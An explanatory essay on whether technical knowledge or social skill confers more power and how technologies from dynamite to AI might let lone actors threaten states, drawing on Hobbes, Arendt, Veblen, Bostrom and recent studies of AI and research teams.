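# Technical Knowledge, Social Skill and Power: How Advanced Technology Could Change World Politics

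## Two sources of power: what you know and who will help you

People affect the world in two broad ways. They can use their knowledge of how things work to build a bridge, cure a disease or disable a power station. They can also get other people to act for them, as a general or a party leader does. Almost everyone relies on both, in different proportions, and these proportions matter for politics because they help determine who becomes powerful.

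Political philosophers have compared technical knowledge and the ability to win other people's help as sources of power since at least the seventeenth century, and have mostly ranked the second higher. Advances in weapons, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) have reopened the question. Some people argue that as tools become stronger and more complex, knowledge becomes more valuable relative to the ability to win people over, until a single person with advanced tools could threaten a whole country. Some critics think power will continue to depend on cooperation, whatever the tools. Others expect AI to make expertise abundant, leaving trust and charm scarce. Still others think that whoever controls the machines will have more power than either experts or persuaders. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "skill" and "power" in several senses.

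### Technical skill and social skill

Technical skill, which some writers call rational skill, is the ability to understand and change the physical or digital world through knowledge and reasoning. Social skill is the ability to win other people's trust, obedience or help, whether by persuasion, charm, bargaining or leadership. The sociologist Neil Fligstein, in *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields*, defines it as "the ability to induce cooperation in others". For example, picking a lock takes technical skill, while getting a guard to open the door takes social skill, because he must trust the person, fear them or mistake them for someone else.

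Management writers have long drawn a similar distinction. In a *Harvard Business Review* article whose text appears in BINUS University's *Business Engineering (BE) and Harvard Business Review's 3 Skill Approach*, Robert L. Katz divided an administrator's abilities into technical, human and conceptual skill. Technical skill is proficiency in a specific activity with its own methods and procedures. According to The Open University's summary, it is the easiest of the three to learn. eCampusOntario's *Katz's Three Skills* adds that people need less of it as they rise in an organisation. This fits ordinary experience, since a leader who can recruit engineers does not have to be one. An expert can also sell a service and use the money to hire people, but then needs social skill to manage them.

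Katz thought it unrealistic to treat the three skills as unrelated, and technical and social skill overlap too. Strategy, for example, uses both. A commander planning a campaign works out distances and fuel, which is technical reasoning, but also has to guess what the enemy believes and persuade the officers to follow the plan. Deception also mixes the two. A fraudster who steals passwords may need a forged web page and a plausible story, and either is useless without the other. Managers have to understand both accounts and colleagues. Reasoning about people is also different from winning them over. An analyst with no charm might use data to predict which message will move a crowd, which is a technical way to get a social result. So evidence that clever strategists or good liars do well does not tell us much about which of the two skills is worth more.

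### The power to rule and the power to destroy

The philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects" in "The Forms of Power", a chapter of his 1938 book *Power*. Power in this sense comes in amounts, but Russell saw that the amounts are often impossible to compare. If two artists both want to paint well and get rich, and one only paints well while the other only gets rich, nobody can say which has more power. The same problem arises in comparing someone who can govern a country with someone who can wreck one.

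This report therefore distinguishes the power to rule, which is the ability to direct what many people do over a long time, from the power to destroy, which is the ability to cause great harm whether or not anyone obeys.

Charles de Gaulle's position in 1968 illustrates how the power to rule has to be renewed. After a student revolt shook the French state, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see General Massu and other commanders stationed there. The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969), in *On Violence*, interpreted the trip as a request for support, which de Gaulle got by making concessions. She remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

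Russell (1938), in *Leaders and followers*, uses a bomber pilot as an example of the power to destroy. Bruno Mussolini, a son of the Italian dictator, flew bombers in the invasion of Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in the 1930s and afterwards described setting fire to hills and villages as amusing. By his account, about five thousand people died inside one ring of fire. Russell points out that the airman needs to know only that burning to death is unpleasant, while an orator needs a good deal of intuitive psychology.

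Bruno Mussolini did not need the people on the ground to obey him, but he still depended on cooperation. An air force had trained him, and a great many people had built, fuelled and armed the aircraft. A pure case of power without cooperation would be one person with a self-made weapon and no organisation behind it. Much of the modern dispute is about whether such a person could do harm on a national scale.

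Threats also blur the line between the two kinds of power, because a person who can destroy something can make demands in return for leaving it alone. Arendt conceded this when she wrote that a gun produces "the most instant and perfect obedience", the kind a robber with a knife can count on. A robber can take a wallet once this way, but taxing unwilling people every year requires collectors, clerks and courts, and the robber would have to find people willing to fill those posts.

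### "Power to" and "power over"

Philosophers draw a separate distinction between "power to", which is the ability to do something, and "power over", which is a relation between people. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) explains that Alice has power over Bob if, at a minimum, she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can affect him in three ways. She can make his life go better or worse directly, for instance by breaking his arm. She can change his options, for instance by threatening to have his arm broken unless he hands over his employer's secrets. Or she can change his beliefs and desires, for instance by showing him evidence that revealing the secrets would benefit society.

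Both notions have a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces "power over" to the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone could carry out their will despite resistance. For power as ability, it cites Hanna Pitkin, who pointed out that the word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able. Theorists still disagree about how the two are related. In later work, Steven Lukes treats power over others as one ability among many, the ability to impose one's will. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the word has two meanings and that it is a mistake to unite them in one theory.

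The question of technology and power does not depend on who is right about that. Technical and social skill can each produce either "power to" or "power over", though it is easy to pair technical skill with the first and social skill with the second. In another of Lazar's variations, Alice hacks Bob's computer so that his emails upload to a server where she can read them. Her means are entirely technical, and she gains power over Bob. Someone who talks thirty neighbours into crewing a lifeboat has used social skill to create an ability to rescue people, without dominating anyone.

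Lazar also proposes three measures of power over others, which help show how ruling differs from destroying. Degree is how much one person can do to another, up to deciding whether they live. Scope is how much of the other person's life and how many of their choices the power covers. Concentration is how many people the same holder has power over. A lone attacker with a terrible weapon might score very high on degree and concentration but low on scope. A government scores high on scope because it sets school hours and parking fines as well as prison terms. In Lazar's view, AI increases both kinds of power. It adds to what people can do, mostly for those who already have advantages, though language models could also help people who cannot afford professional expertise. Lazar regards more ability to do harmless things as simply good, but it is hard to add to that ability without also adding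 to the ability to do harm.

### Hobbes on plots, alliances and the sciences

Thomas Hobbes described both sources of power in one sentence of chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), his defence of strong government. He argues that nature has made people roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by "confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. Machination means plotting, such as planning a poisoning or a stabbing at night, which a person with enough nerve can do without followers. Confederacy requires the ability to bring frightened people together.

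Hobbes's plotter can kill even the strongest person, who has to sleep, but nothing in the chapter suggests that the same plotter could destroy a commonwealth. Hobbes proposes the commonwealth as the remedy for this danger. Because everyone can be killed by someone, nobody feels safe. A man who farms good land must expect others to arrive "with forces united" to take it, and this fear ends only when a common power overawes everyone.

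Hobbes then claims that minds are even more equal than bodies, but he makes an often overlooked exception for science, by which he means skill in reasoning from general and infallible rules. Very few people have this skill, and only in a few things, because nobody is born with it and experience alone does not teach it. Technical knowledge is therefore among the most unequally shared human abilities.

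The tenth chapter of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, "Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness", defines a man's power as his present means to obtain some future apparent good. The greatest human power combines the powers of most men, by consent, in a single person or body, as a state does. Friends and servants are power because they are "strengths united". Most of the other means Hobbes lists are power because they attract people. Riches bring friends and servants if their owner is generous, but otherwise only make him a target. A reputation for power draws those who need protection. Eloquence is power because it looks like prudence, and people entrust their affairs to the prudent.

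Hobbes calls the sciences, by contrast, "small power" because they are "not eminent", since only someone who has already learned a good deal of science can tell who else has it. His argument is about reputation, and he does not claim that science is unable to do things. A brilliant mathematician whose talent nobody can recognise will gather no followers, and if power is mostly followers, the mathematician has little of it.

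The next paragraph of the chapter comes close to undoing the ranking. Hobbes writes that fortification, the making of engines and other instruments of war are power because they help in defence and victory. He calls science, namely mathematics, their true mother, but says that ordinary people mistake the midwife, the craftsman who builds the engine, for the mother. Knowledge therefore has a second route to power, which does not depend on anyone's good opinion. A cannon breaches a wall whether or not the garrison admires the man who calculated its range. In Hobbes's day this route was limited, because a cannon needed a foundry, a crew and usually an army around it, so the benefit of the mathematics went to whoever commanded the army. That limit was specific to the cannon of the seventeenth century. Hobbes says that a man's worth is a price that varies with the need and judgement of others,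 so that a good commander is worth more in war than in peace, and a mathematician's worth could presumably change too.

### Arendt on violence and its instruments

Arendt wrote *On Violence* three centuries after Hobbes, at a time of student revolts and nuclear arsenals, and defined "power" more narrowly than Hobbes or Russell did. For Arendt, power is the human ability to act in concert. It belongs to a group, never to an individual, and lasts only as long as the group holds together. She calls what an individual has "strength". Violence differs from both because it depends on implements, which multiply a person's natural strength and, in the last stage of their development, can replace it. By these definitions, the ability to destroy is not a form of power.

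According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jürgen Habermas objected that the narrow definition of power leaves out imposing one's will on others, which is much of what people want to understand when they study power. *Hannah Arendt's Reflections on Violence and Power* defends the sharp distinction between power and violence, while granting that the two are often combined. Arendt's vocabulary is awkward to use, but her distinction is very useful for understanding what power and violence each depend on, because it isolates the role of instruments.

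Arendt argues that power always needs numbers of people, whereas violence can manage without them up to a point. At the extreme, power is "All against One" and violence is "One against All", which no single person could manage without instruments. Numbers normally win, since weapons need people to use them. A government outguns its citizens only while its soldiers obey, and in the Hungarian revolution of 1956 arms changed hands within hours. Even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. David Hume made a related point in the eighteenth century when he traced government to opinion. Arendt concludes that violence can destroy power but cannot create it.

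Arendt thought that only robot soldiers could change the dominance of power over violence, because they would remove the human factor completely and might let one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased. Elsewhere in the essay, Arendt cites forecasts from the late 1960s that biological weapons would enable small groups to upset the strategic balance, and that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. The second forecast was far too early. These passages seem to conflict with Arendt's statement that single men without supporters never have enough power to use violence successfully. They are consistent if "successfully" means gaining or keeping control. If it means doing enormous damage, biological weapons would be a counterexample once someone could make and use them alone.

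In 1938 Russell had gone further, suggesting that machines might change how people rule as well as how they destroy. He thought a technically trained oligarchy that controlled aircraft, navies, power stations and motor transport could set up a dictatorship "demanding almost no conciliation of subjects". It could starve a rebellious region or cut off its light and heat. But the oligarchs would still have to conciliate one another, and in 1938 ships needed sailors and power stations needed stokers. Russell's scenario, like Hobbes's engines and Arendt's push button, depends on how many people must willingly help operate the instrument. If one person could make and operate an instrument strong enough to harm millions, the sciences might no longer be a small power, and all might no longer be stronger than one.

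## The argument that technology favours knowledge over people skills

Hobbes allowed that mathematics could give people power through engines of war, even though few would admire or follow a mathematician. The argument that technology favours knowledge over social skill extends this point from weapons to tools of every kind. It has four steps:

1. Tools multiply what one person can do. The driver of a mechanical digger moves more earth in a day than dozens of people with shovels.
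2. Complex tools reward the people who understand them. Almost anyone can use a shovel, but few people can design a digger or repair its hydraulics.
3. Nature cannot be persuaded. Charm may win an engineer the contract for a bridge, but it has no effect on whether the bridge stands up.
4. So, as tools improve, knowledge yields a growing share of power and the ability to win people over yields a shrinking share.

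The first three steps are hard to dispute, though the second needs a qualification. Many tools become easier to use as their inner workings become more complex, so the people who design and repair a tool often gain more from its complexity than the people who use it.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. Persuasion has no effect on a steel beam, but making one still depends on persuading or paying people to mine the ore, run the mill and guard the gate. A tool that multiplies one person's work can also multiply the work of a whole organisation, so anyone who defends the fourth step has to explain why experts would gain more from better tools than organisations would.

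### Veblen's engineers

In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued that modern industry was becoming too complex for its owners to understand. He thought only engineers would be able to run it, and that businessmen would sooner or later have to give it up. The book collects essays he published in the magazine *The Dial* in 1919.

In the third essay of *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen traced the owners' ignorance to specialisation. Early in the Industrial Revolution, the man who designed the machines often ran the workshop and managed the money too. As machinery grew more complex, these jobs separated. Engineers worked out what a factory could make and how, while businessmen decided how much it should make and had the last word. Every technical advance required more specialised knowledge, so the businessmen understood less and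 less of what they controlled. They distrusted the engineers but could not do without them. Veblen called the engineers the "General Staff" of industry and thought that the machinery would be junk without their constant attention.

The businessmen were good at selling. In the fifth essay of *The Engineers and the Price System*, Veblen guessed that about half of what consumers paid went on the costs and profits of salesmanship. He also guessed that competent engineers could raise output by several hundred per cent if they ran industry for production instead of profit. The second figure is hard to believe, but the two guesses show that Veblen thought industry ran on technical skill while much of the money went to people with social skill.

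Complexity also gave the engineers power, because the parts of the industrial system depended on one another so closely that a breakdown in one place could quickly spread. Veblen thought the margin for error was shrinking. In the last essay of *The Engineers and the Price System*, he concluded that the technicians could halt the country's industry within a few weeks by going on strike. They could use the strike to abolish "absentee ownership", meaning the ownership of factories and other productive property by people who do not work with it. A council of experts, which he called a "soviet of technicians", would then run the economy.

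Veblen thought this plan would need the cooperation of several thousand technicians across many industries, so his argument is that knowledge gives power to a profession, not to any single engineer. The engineers would first have to organise themselves, which takes social skill.

### The sovereign individual

In *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), the American investment writer James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, a former editor of *The Times* of London, applied the argument to individuals. They believed that what people can gain or lose through violence determines how they organise their societies. Industrial technology had favoured large states, because a steel mill or a port needs protection and cannot move to avoid tax. Large employers also made income tax easy to collect, since they could deduct it from wages.

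Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected computers to undo all this. A skilled person with a portable computer could earn money anywhere, hide transactions with encryption and keep savings in digital money that no government issued. Governments would have to compete for such people as shops compete for customers. They predicted that governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 per cent and that the nation state would not survive in its existing form. Computing would also make small groups more effective at violence by reducing the number of people a group needed.

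According to Davidson and Rees-Mogg, nobody online would see a person's race, looks or age, so only ability would count. In computer warfare, it would not matter how many programmers had written a program, only whether it worked. They inferred that "one bizarre genius, working with digital servants" could in theory have as much effect in a cyberwar as a nation state. Existing states would keep the power "to obliterate, not to command", losing much of their power to rule.

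The inference about the lone genius is weaker than it looks. A working program has the same effect whether one person or a thousand wrote it, but a thousand programmers can try more attacks and can find and repair more of the weaknesses that the genius hopes to exploit. The size of a group stops mattering only if extra people add very little to both attack and defence.

### A simple model

A formula makes it easier to see what the general argument needs. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, since nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose that a person's power is

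P = kT + sH

where k is knowledge, T is the strength of the person's tools, s is social skill and H is the help that social skill brings. The first term is what the person can do alone, and the second is what other people do for them. Let k and s both equal 1 for an ordinary person, and let H be 100.

| Case | Power from knowledge (kT) | Power from help (sH) | Share owed to knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
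| Weak tools (T = 1) | 1 | 100 | about 1% |
| Strong tools for the individual only (T = 1,000) | 1,000 | 100 | about 91% |
| The same strong tools for the helpers too | 1,000 | 100,000 | about 1% |

In the second row, which is the argument's best case, stronger tools shift the advantage from social skill to knowledge. With weak tools, someone with ten times the ordinary social skill has about ten times the ordinary power, while someone with ten times the ordinary knowledge has only 9 per cent more power than an ordinary person. With strong tools, the knowledgeable person has about nine times the ordinary power and the socially skilled person has less than twice.

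In the third row the helpers get the same tools, and the share of the person's power that comes from knowledge falls back to where it started. A partial improvement in the helpers' tools would cause most of this fall. When T is 1,000, knowledge supplies the larger part of the person's power only if H has risen less than tenfold, so in this example the lone person's tools must improve over a hundred times as much as the organisation's. The argument therefore holds only if technology strengthens a lone person much more than it strengthens an organisation.

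Some tools may favour technical knowledge over people skills. With good encryption, one person can lock a file that a large agency cannot open, and a thousand assistants would not make the encryption any stronger. An aircraft carrier, by contrast, is useless without a crew of thousands.

Adding the two terms also assumes that knowledge and help can replace each other, but often each makes the other more useful. Surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists, for example, can do little without one another. If power were instead kT multiplied by sH, stronger tools would make everyone who has helpers more powerful, but doubling one's social skill would still double one's power. Better tools would therefore never reduce the relative value of social skill.

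The power to destroy depends on the absolute size of kT, not its share of total power. People who want to rule have to compete with rivals, so better tools help them little if their rivals get the same ones. An attacker, by contrast, only has to be able to do a certain amount of damage. Suppose that wrecking a city takes 500 units of power. Nobody could do it alone with weak tools, but anyone with ordinary knowledge could do it with tools of strength 1,000, even in the third row of the table, where knowledge accounts for about 1 per cent of power.

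The claim that one person could come to threaten a country can therefore be true even if organisations remain a hundred times stronger than any individual. But organisations can use their strength to make such an attack harder, for example by guarding laboratories or stockpiling vaccines. How much this helps depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how hard it is to attack with a given technology compared with defending against it.

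### What became of Veblen's prediction

American engineers never held Veblen's strike, and the owners kept control of industry. Veblen had already written in the last essay of *The Engineers and the Price System* that there need be "no fear, and no hope" of such a revolution in America, and he repeatedly said that the owners were safe "just yet".

Most of his reasons concern social skill. The engineers were scattered employees who had never made plans together and were fairly content with their position. Workers in transport and heavy industry had little sympathy for them and belonged to rival unions. The public trusted businessmen and regarded technicians as over-specialised cranks, and the technicians saw themselves in much the same way.

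Veblen thought the engineers would need at least the tolerance of the population and the active support of skilled workers. Without these, a strike would cause only temporary hardship, because the engineers could not set up a working system of their own. He therefore listed a long publicity campaign among the first preparations. He was also unsure that engineers would govern industry well, and wrote in the third essay that their best might not be good enough.

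Scholars disagree about whether Veblen meant the book as a forecast. Knoedler and Mayhew (1999), in *Thorstein Veblen and the Engineers*, argue against earlier interpreters who took it as a serious prediction of an engineers' revolution. Those interpreters often traced the book to Veblen's meetings with progressive engineers at the New School for Social Research in New York, just after the First World War. Knoedler and Mayhew reply that he had written about technicians in similar terms in 1900 and 1904, and that engineers had been making similar arguments since the 1880s. By 1919 the engineers' movement was fading, as he must have known. In their view, Veblen was restating an old analysis for a wider public and remained a detached observer.

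*Veblen and the Political Economy of the Engineer* (Stabile, 1986) also finds much common ground between Veblen and the engineers, who had concluded from their work in corporations that business methods made production inefficient. But Veblen wanted more than efficient factories, and *Veblen and the Political Economy of Technocracy* (Stabile, 1987) describes him as looking for a group with technological values that could change society.

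Veblen's essays are most naturally read as claiming that if anyone displaced the owners of American industry, it would have to be the engineers, and that the engineers were in no position to do it. This is a much weaker claim than people usually attribute to him, and it is not refuted by the fact that the revolution never came.

### The technocracy movement

Others had fewer doubts about rule by engineers. According to The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, a history of the movement, Veblen was a founding member of the Technical Alliance, a small group of specialists that formed in 1919 to study waste in American industry. The group had no real plan for gaining power and had disbanded by 1921. Another member, Howard Scott, called himself an engineer and had few scientific credentials but a lot of charisma.

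The Great Depression gave Scott a second chance. He and several others, including the geophysicist Marion King Hubbert, revived the group as the Committee on Technocracy. By the end of 1932, newspapers across the country were writing about it. Then reporters began asking about Scott's qualifications. The committee split in January 1933, and later that month Scott gave a rambling speech to about four hundred bankers, economists, artists and other prominent New Yorkers. He declined to answer his critics and told them time would tell. Historians have linked the movement's decline to this speech.

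Scott's new organisation, Technocracy Incorporated, still claimed a large following in the late 1930s. Its supporters wore grey, drove grey cars and attended mass rallies. But the movement now attracted artists and writers more than engineers. Canada banned it in 1940, and it almost disappeared after the Second World War.

The technocrats wanted rule by experts, but their movement depended on one man's charm and suffered badly when that charm failed him. This suggests that experts who want to govern have to win followers like anyone else, at least while other people operate the machines. It is a poor test of whether technical knowledge gives people power, since few of the technocrats had much technical expertise and they did not control any machines.

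### What became of the sovereign individual

Davidson and Rees-Mogg were right about some of the technology. Digital money that no government issues now exists, and many skilled people work for employers in other countries. Their political forecasts were much less accurate. No rich country has lost close to half its tax revenue, and the nation state is still the main form of government.

The investor Peter Thiel admired Davidson and Rees-Mogg's book but discussed its mistakes in his preface to the 2020 edition. He thought its largest mistake was to miss the rise of China, whose government built a version of the information age around the state. The book had presented Hong Kong as a model for the places that would flourish in the new era, and Thiel noted that China had since crushed it. He thought that strong cryptography still favoured individuals, but that AI might in theory allow central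 control of an entire economy.

China is a good example of the third row of the table. Computers made individuals more capable, as Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected, but governments used them too. A government that can monitor payments and messages automatically may need fewer officials to control the same number of people.

### More specialists and longer supply chains

Advanced technology may also make people need more help from others. A blacksmith can make a knife from a bar of iron, but nobody can make a modern computer chip alone. Veblen recognised this in the fifth essay of *The Engineers and the Price System*, where he described industry as a delicate balance of parts, none of which could do its work by itself. If every improvement in tools adds more suppliers and specialists, it also makes the experts who use those tools more dependent on other people.

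However, using a tool usually takes much less cooperation than making it. Someone buying a laptop needs money but does not have to win over the miners and chip designers who helped make it. A long supply chain limits a lone expert mainly when someone in it can refuse to sell or report a suspicious order.

Knowledge has also become harder for one person to hold. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge" in 2009. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add anything to it. They can study longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need partners. *Sails and Anchors* (2023) draws on Jones's work to link the growth of scientific knowledge to larger teams and greater specialisation. If this is the main effect of progress, better tools raise the value of people who can recruit specialists and get them to work together.

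Milojević (2014), in *Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution*, found that teams have grown significantly in most fields over recent decades, but her model suggests that the burden of knowledge is not the only cause. In the model, core teams form at random, and very few start out large. Some then add members at a rate that depends on how productive their existing members have been. Teams therefore grow partly because success attracts collaborators, much as Hobbes thought a reputation for power attracts followers.

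Large teams also have disadvantages. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017) cites research in which people in large groups produced fewer ideas, remembered less of what they had learned and rejected outside views more often. Its main conclusion, stated in the title, means that small groups may still do the most original work. The growth of teams therefore does not prove that every important advance now needs a large one.

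### Whether AI reverses the trend

AI could lighten the burden of knowledge, because a researcher can give a model some of the work that once required a coauthor. Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, looked for this effect in a database of more than 300 million scholarly works. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades, but the trend shifted upward in 23 of 26 fields after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 11 fields the share began to rise, and in most of the others it fell more slowly or levelled off.

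The change appeared among both established researchers and newcomers, and it was at least as strong among people who were not used to publishing alone. Researchers who wrote solo papers stayed close to the subjects of their earlier joint work. Their papers covered a range of topics about 23 per cent narrower than the papers of people who published with coauthors. Solo papers in general also shifted towards computation, where AI models help most. Matsui's own paper fits the pattern, as Matsui wrote it alone and used AI models to help develop and debug the code for the analysis.

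Matsui cautions that the evidence is correlational. The end of pandemic-era publishing may have contributed to the rise in solo papers, and some of the new ones may be low-quality work mass-produced with AI. Solo papers also remain a small minority. The study suggests that AI can replace some collaborators in some kinds of research, which is far too little to support the general argument.

Researchers seem to be dividing work more sharply within teams. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that fewer researchers now share the same activities and that they are becoming more specialised within their teams. It links both changes to AI and finds them mainly in newly formed teams. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) also reports less overlap between coauthors' contributions, and suggests that AI may let smaller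 teams work across several specialisms. A researcher who can do more alone may still choose to work with others, but on a more separate part of the project.

Other evidence points towards larger teams. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) describes teams as still expanding in 2023–2025, compared with 2010–2014, while their papers' topics narrowed. This does not contradict Matsui, who found that the growth in average team size levelled off or reversed in most fields only after 2022. Papers from companies that work on AI provide a sharper contrast, with an average of about 4.6 authors in 2021 and 7.7 in 2025, according to estimates in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026). The people who develop AI seem to need more colleagues than before, even if AI lets its users work alone.

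*Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) explains the mixed results by distinguishing two effects. When AI replaces human work, it favours small teams and less experienced researchers. When it adds to what people can already do, it may favour large, established teams, which have more skills and resources to build on. These effects match the second and third rows of the table, and both seem to be happening at once. The balance could change quickly, because these studies mostly cover work from before 2026 and AI models can now do much longer research tasks by themselves.

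The differences between fields may matter more than the average. Matsui found almost no change in chemistry, chemical engineering or physics, and suggests that AI cannot easily replace coauthors who do laboratory work or operate instruments. Anyone trying to build a physical weapon alone would face a similar difficulty, because someone would have to do the practical work as well as the reasoning.

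## The argument that one person could come to threaten a country

Since 2000 several writers have argued that technology could let individuals and small groups cause destruction that once took an army or a state. The argument depends on the claims that some technology will put mass destruction within reach of many people and that at least one of them will use it. Early versions were mostly about the technology, and later ones added more about the people who might use it.

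### Weapons that need only knowledge

The best-known early version of this argument is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which Bill Joy published in the magazine *Wired* while he was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy pointed out that building a nuclear weapon had required raw materials that hardly anyone could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to be large. He expected genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) to remove these obstacles. He thought people could misuse these technologies without large facilities or rare materials, because "knowledge alone will enable the use of them".

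Joy worried most about self-replication. Unlike a bomb, an engineered germ or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release, so an attacker needs less help. An air force has to send a crew to every city it bombs, but a contagious disease spreads from one city to the next on its own.

He also thought secrecy would work less well than it had for nuclear weapons. Companies were developing the new technologies for civilian markets, so governments could hardly confine the research to guarded laboratories. Ideas can also be copied without the mining and refining that nuclear material requires.

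One of Joy's examples was Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured many others with bombs over seventeen years. The case reminded Joy of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and creates a deadly disease. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had studied mathematics instead of molecular biology.

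Joy exaggerated when he wrote "knowledge alone". Genetic engineering still takes equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from other practitioners and cannot get from written instructions. Joy also thought the key breakthrough towards molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost any product molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has built one. The biological part of his case has held up best, and most later versions of the argument rely on it.

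### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin studied older technologies that armed people outside governments. In *Power to the people* (2020), she argues that technology is making ordinary people much more lethal, and that states are gaining power too, but not fast enough to offset this.

In *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*, Cronin explains the change in terms of who can get new inventions. In a closed technological revolution, governments and scientific elites control access, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open one, companies sell the inventions to almost anyone and hobbyists adapt them. Cronin compares today's digital technology with the last open revolution, at the end of the nineteenth century, which produced radio and dynamite.

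Alfred Nobel developed dynamite for civil engineering, but revolutionaries soon used it as a weapon. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, describes how a Russian group used it to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881. In 1920 a single bomb on Wall Street killed 30 people and wounded more than 300. Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that bombings depended heavily on a nearby supply of explosives, although factories and radical movements may both have been common in industrial regions.

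The Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, was light, reliable and simple enough for small bands of insurgents to match government soldiers in close fighting. Egypt, China and the Soviet Union's allies built factories to make it, and tens of thousands of the rifles reached legal and illegal arms markets.

According to Hammes, Cronin found that insurgents look for weapons that are cheap, simple and easy to carry or hide, and have historically not used the most advanced technology. Her cases therefore don't fit well with the claim that technology favours people with technical knowledge. A rebel with a Kalashnikov did not need to know how to design or make one, so the rifle strengthened rebels against states without making technical skill more valuable to them.

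The two weapons also fall well short of the extreme case. A bomber with dynamite could kill a tsar but could not destroy St Petersburg, and the Kalashnikov was most useful to insurgents who already had comrades. Cronin thinks such weapons matter partly because they "help mobilize individuals", meaning they help people gain supporters. She adds that individuals and small groups can now mobilise people, project power and integrate complex systems, all of which once took a national army. They still cannot do so on anything like an army's scale.

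### "Easy nukes"

Nuclear weapons do far more damage than dynamite, but as far as anyone knows, no private person or group has ever had one. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if making one had taken only a battery, a metal object and some glass.

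Bostrom's story begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thinks of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard wants to keep it secret, but he can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. The American government might ban nuclear physics, but the expelled students and professors would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. After the first few explosions, governments could confiscate batteries and ban glass, but glass is everywhere. In the optimistic version, attackers destroy many cities, people flee the others, and the police enforce the bans with informants, raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society is too broken for anyone to put a bomb together.

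Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing or global governance. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In the "easy nukes" case, the danger comes from the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

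The more damage a weapon can do, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people working for a year. If such a team could make only one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might well escape destruction. But if it could make a germ that can kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

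In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, hundreds of people destroy civilisation by each destroying at least one city. They would need no leader and would never have to meet, so they could ruin a country without cooperating. One person acting alone would still find it very hard to make hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The thought experiment shows that cities owe much of their safety from lone nuclear bombers to physics, which makes the material for a bomb hard to produce. Nothing guarantees that the next very destructive technology will be as hard to make, though the thought experiment does not show that a technology that destructive and easy to make exists.

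### Ability and motive

So far, the people able to cause a biological catastrophe and the people who want to cause one have mostly been different people. *Dark Speculation* (2025) takes this idea from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Karnofsky worries that AI could help people who want to cause such a catastrophe gain the skills to do it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality, and therefore a lot to lose and little reason to kill strangers. Kaczynski was an exception, and so apparently was the biodefence researcher behind the anthrax attacks of 2001, but such people are rare.

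Scientific training probably acts as an unintended filter. It takes years of study and laboratory work, and people who cannot concentrate, wait for results or get along with a supervisor often drop out. A would-be attacker has therefore needed some social skill to acquire the technical skill.

Amodei fears that AI will remove this filter and give a "disturbed loner" the ability of a trained virologist. He worries that a model could supply recipes and also guide an average person through a complicated process over weeks or months, helping to correct mistakes much as technical support helps someone fix a computer. This would make up for some of the missing tacit knowledge. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that its models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in some relevant areas, and the company added safeguards to block such help.

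Like someone using a Kalashnikov, the person who gains power in Amodei's scenario has little technical skill, because the tool supplies the knowledge. If he is right, AI could make individuals more dangerous and their own expertise less valuable.

### Adding up small chances

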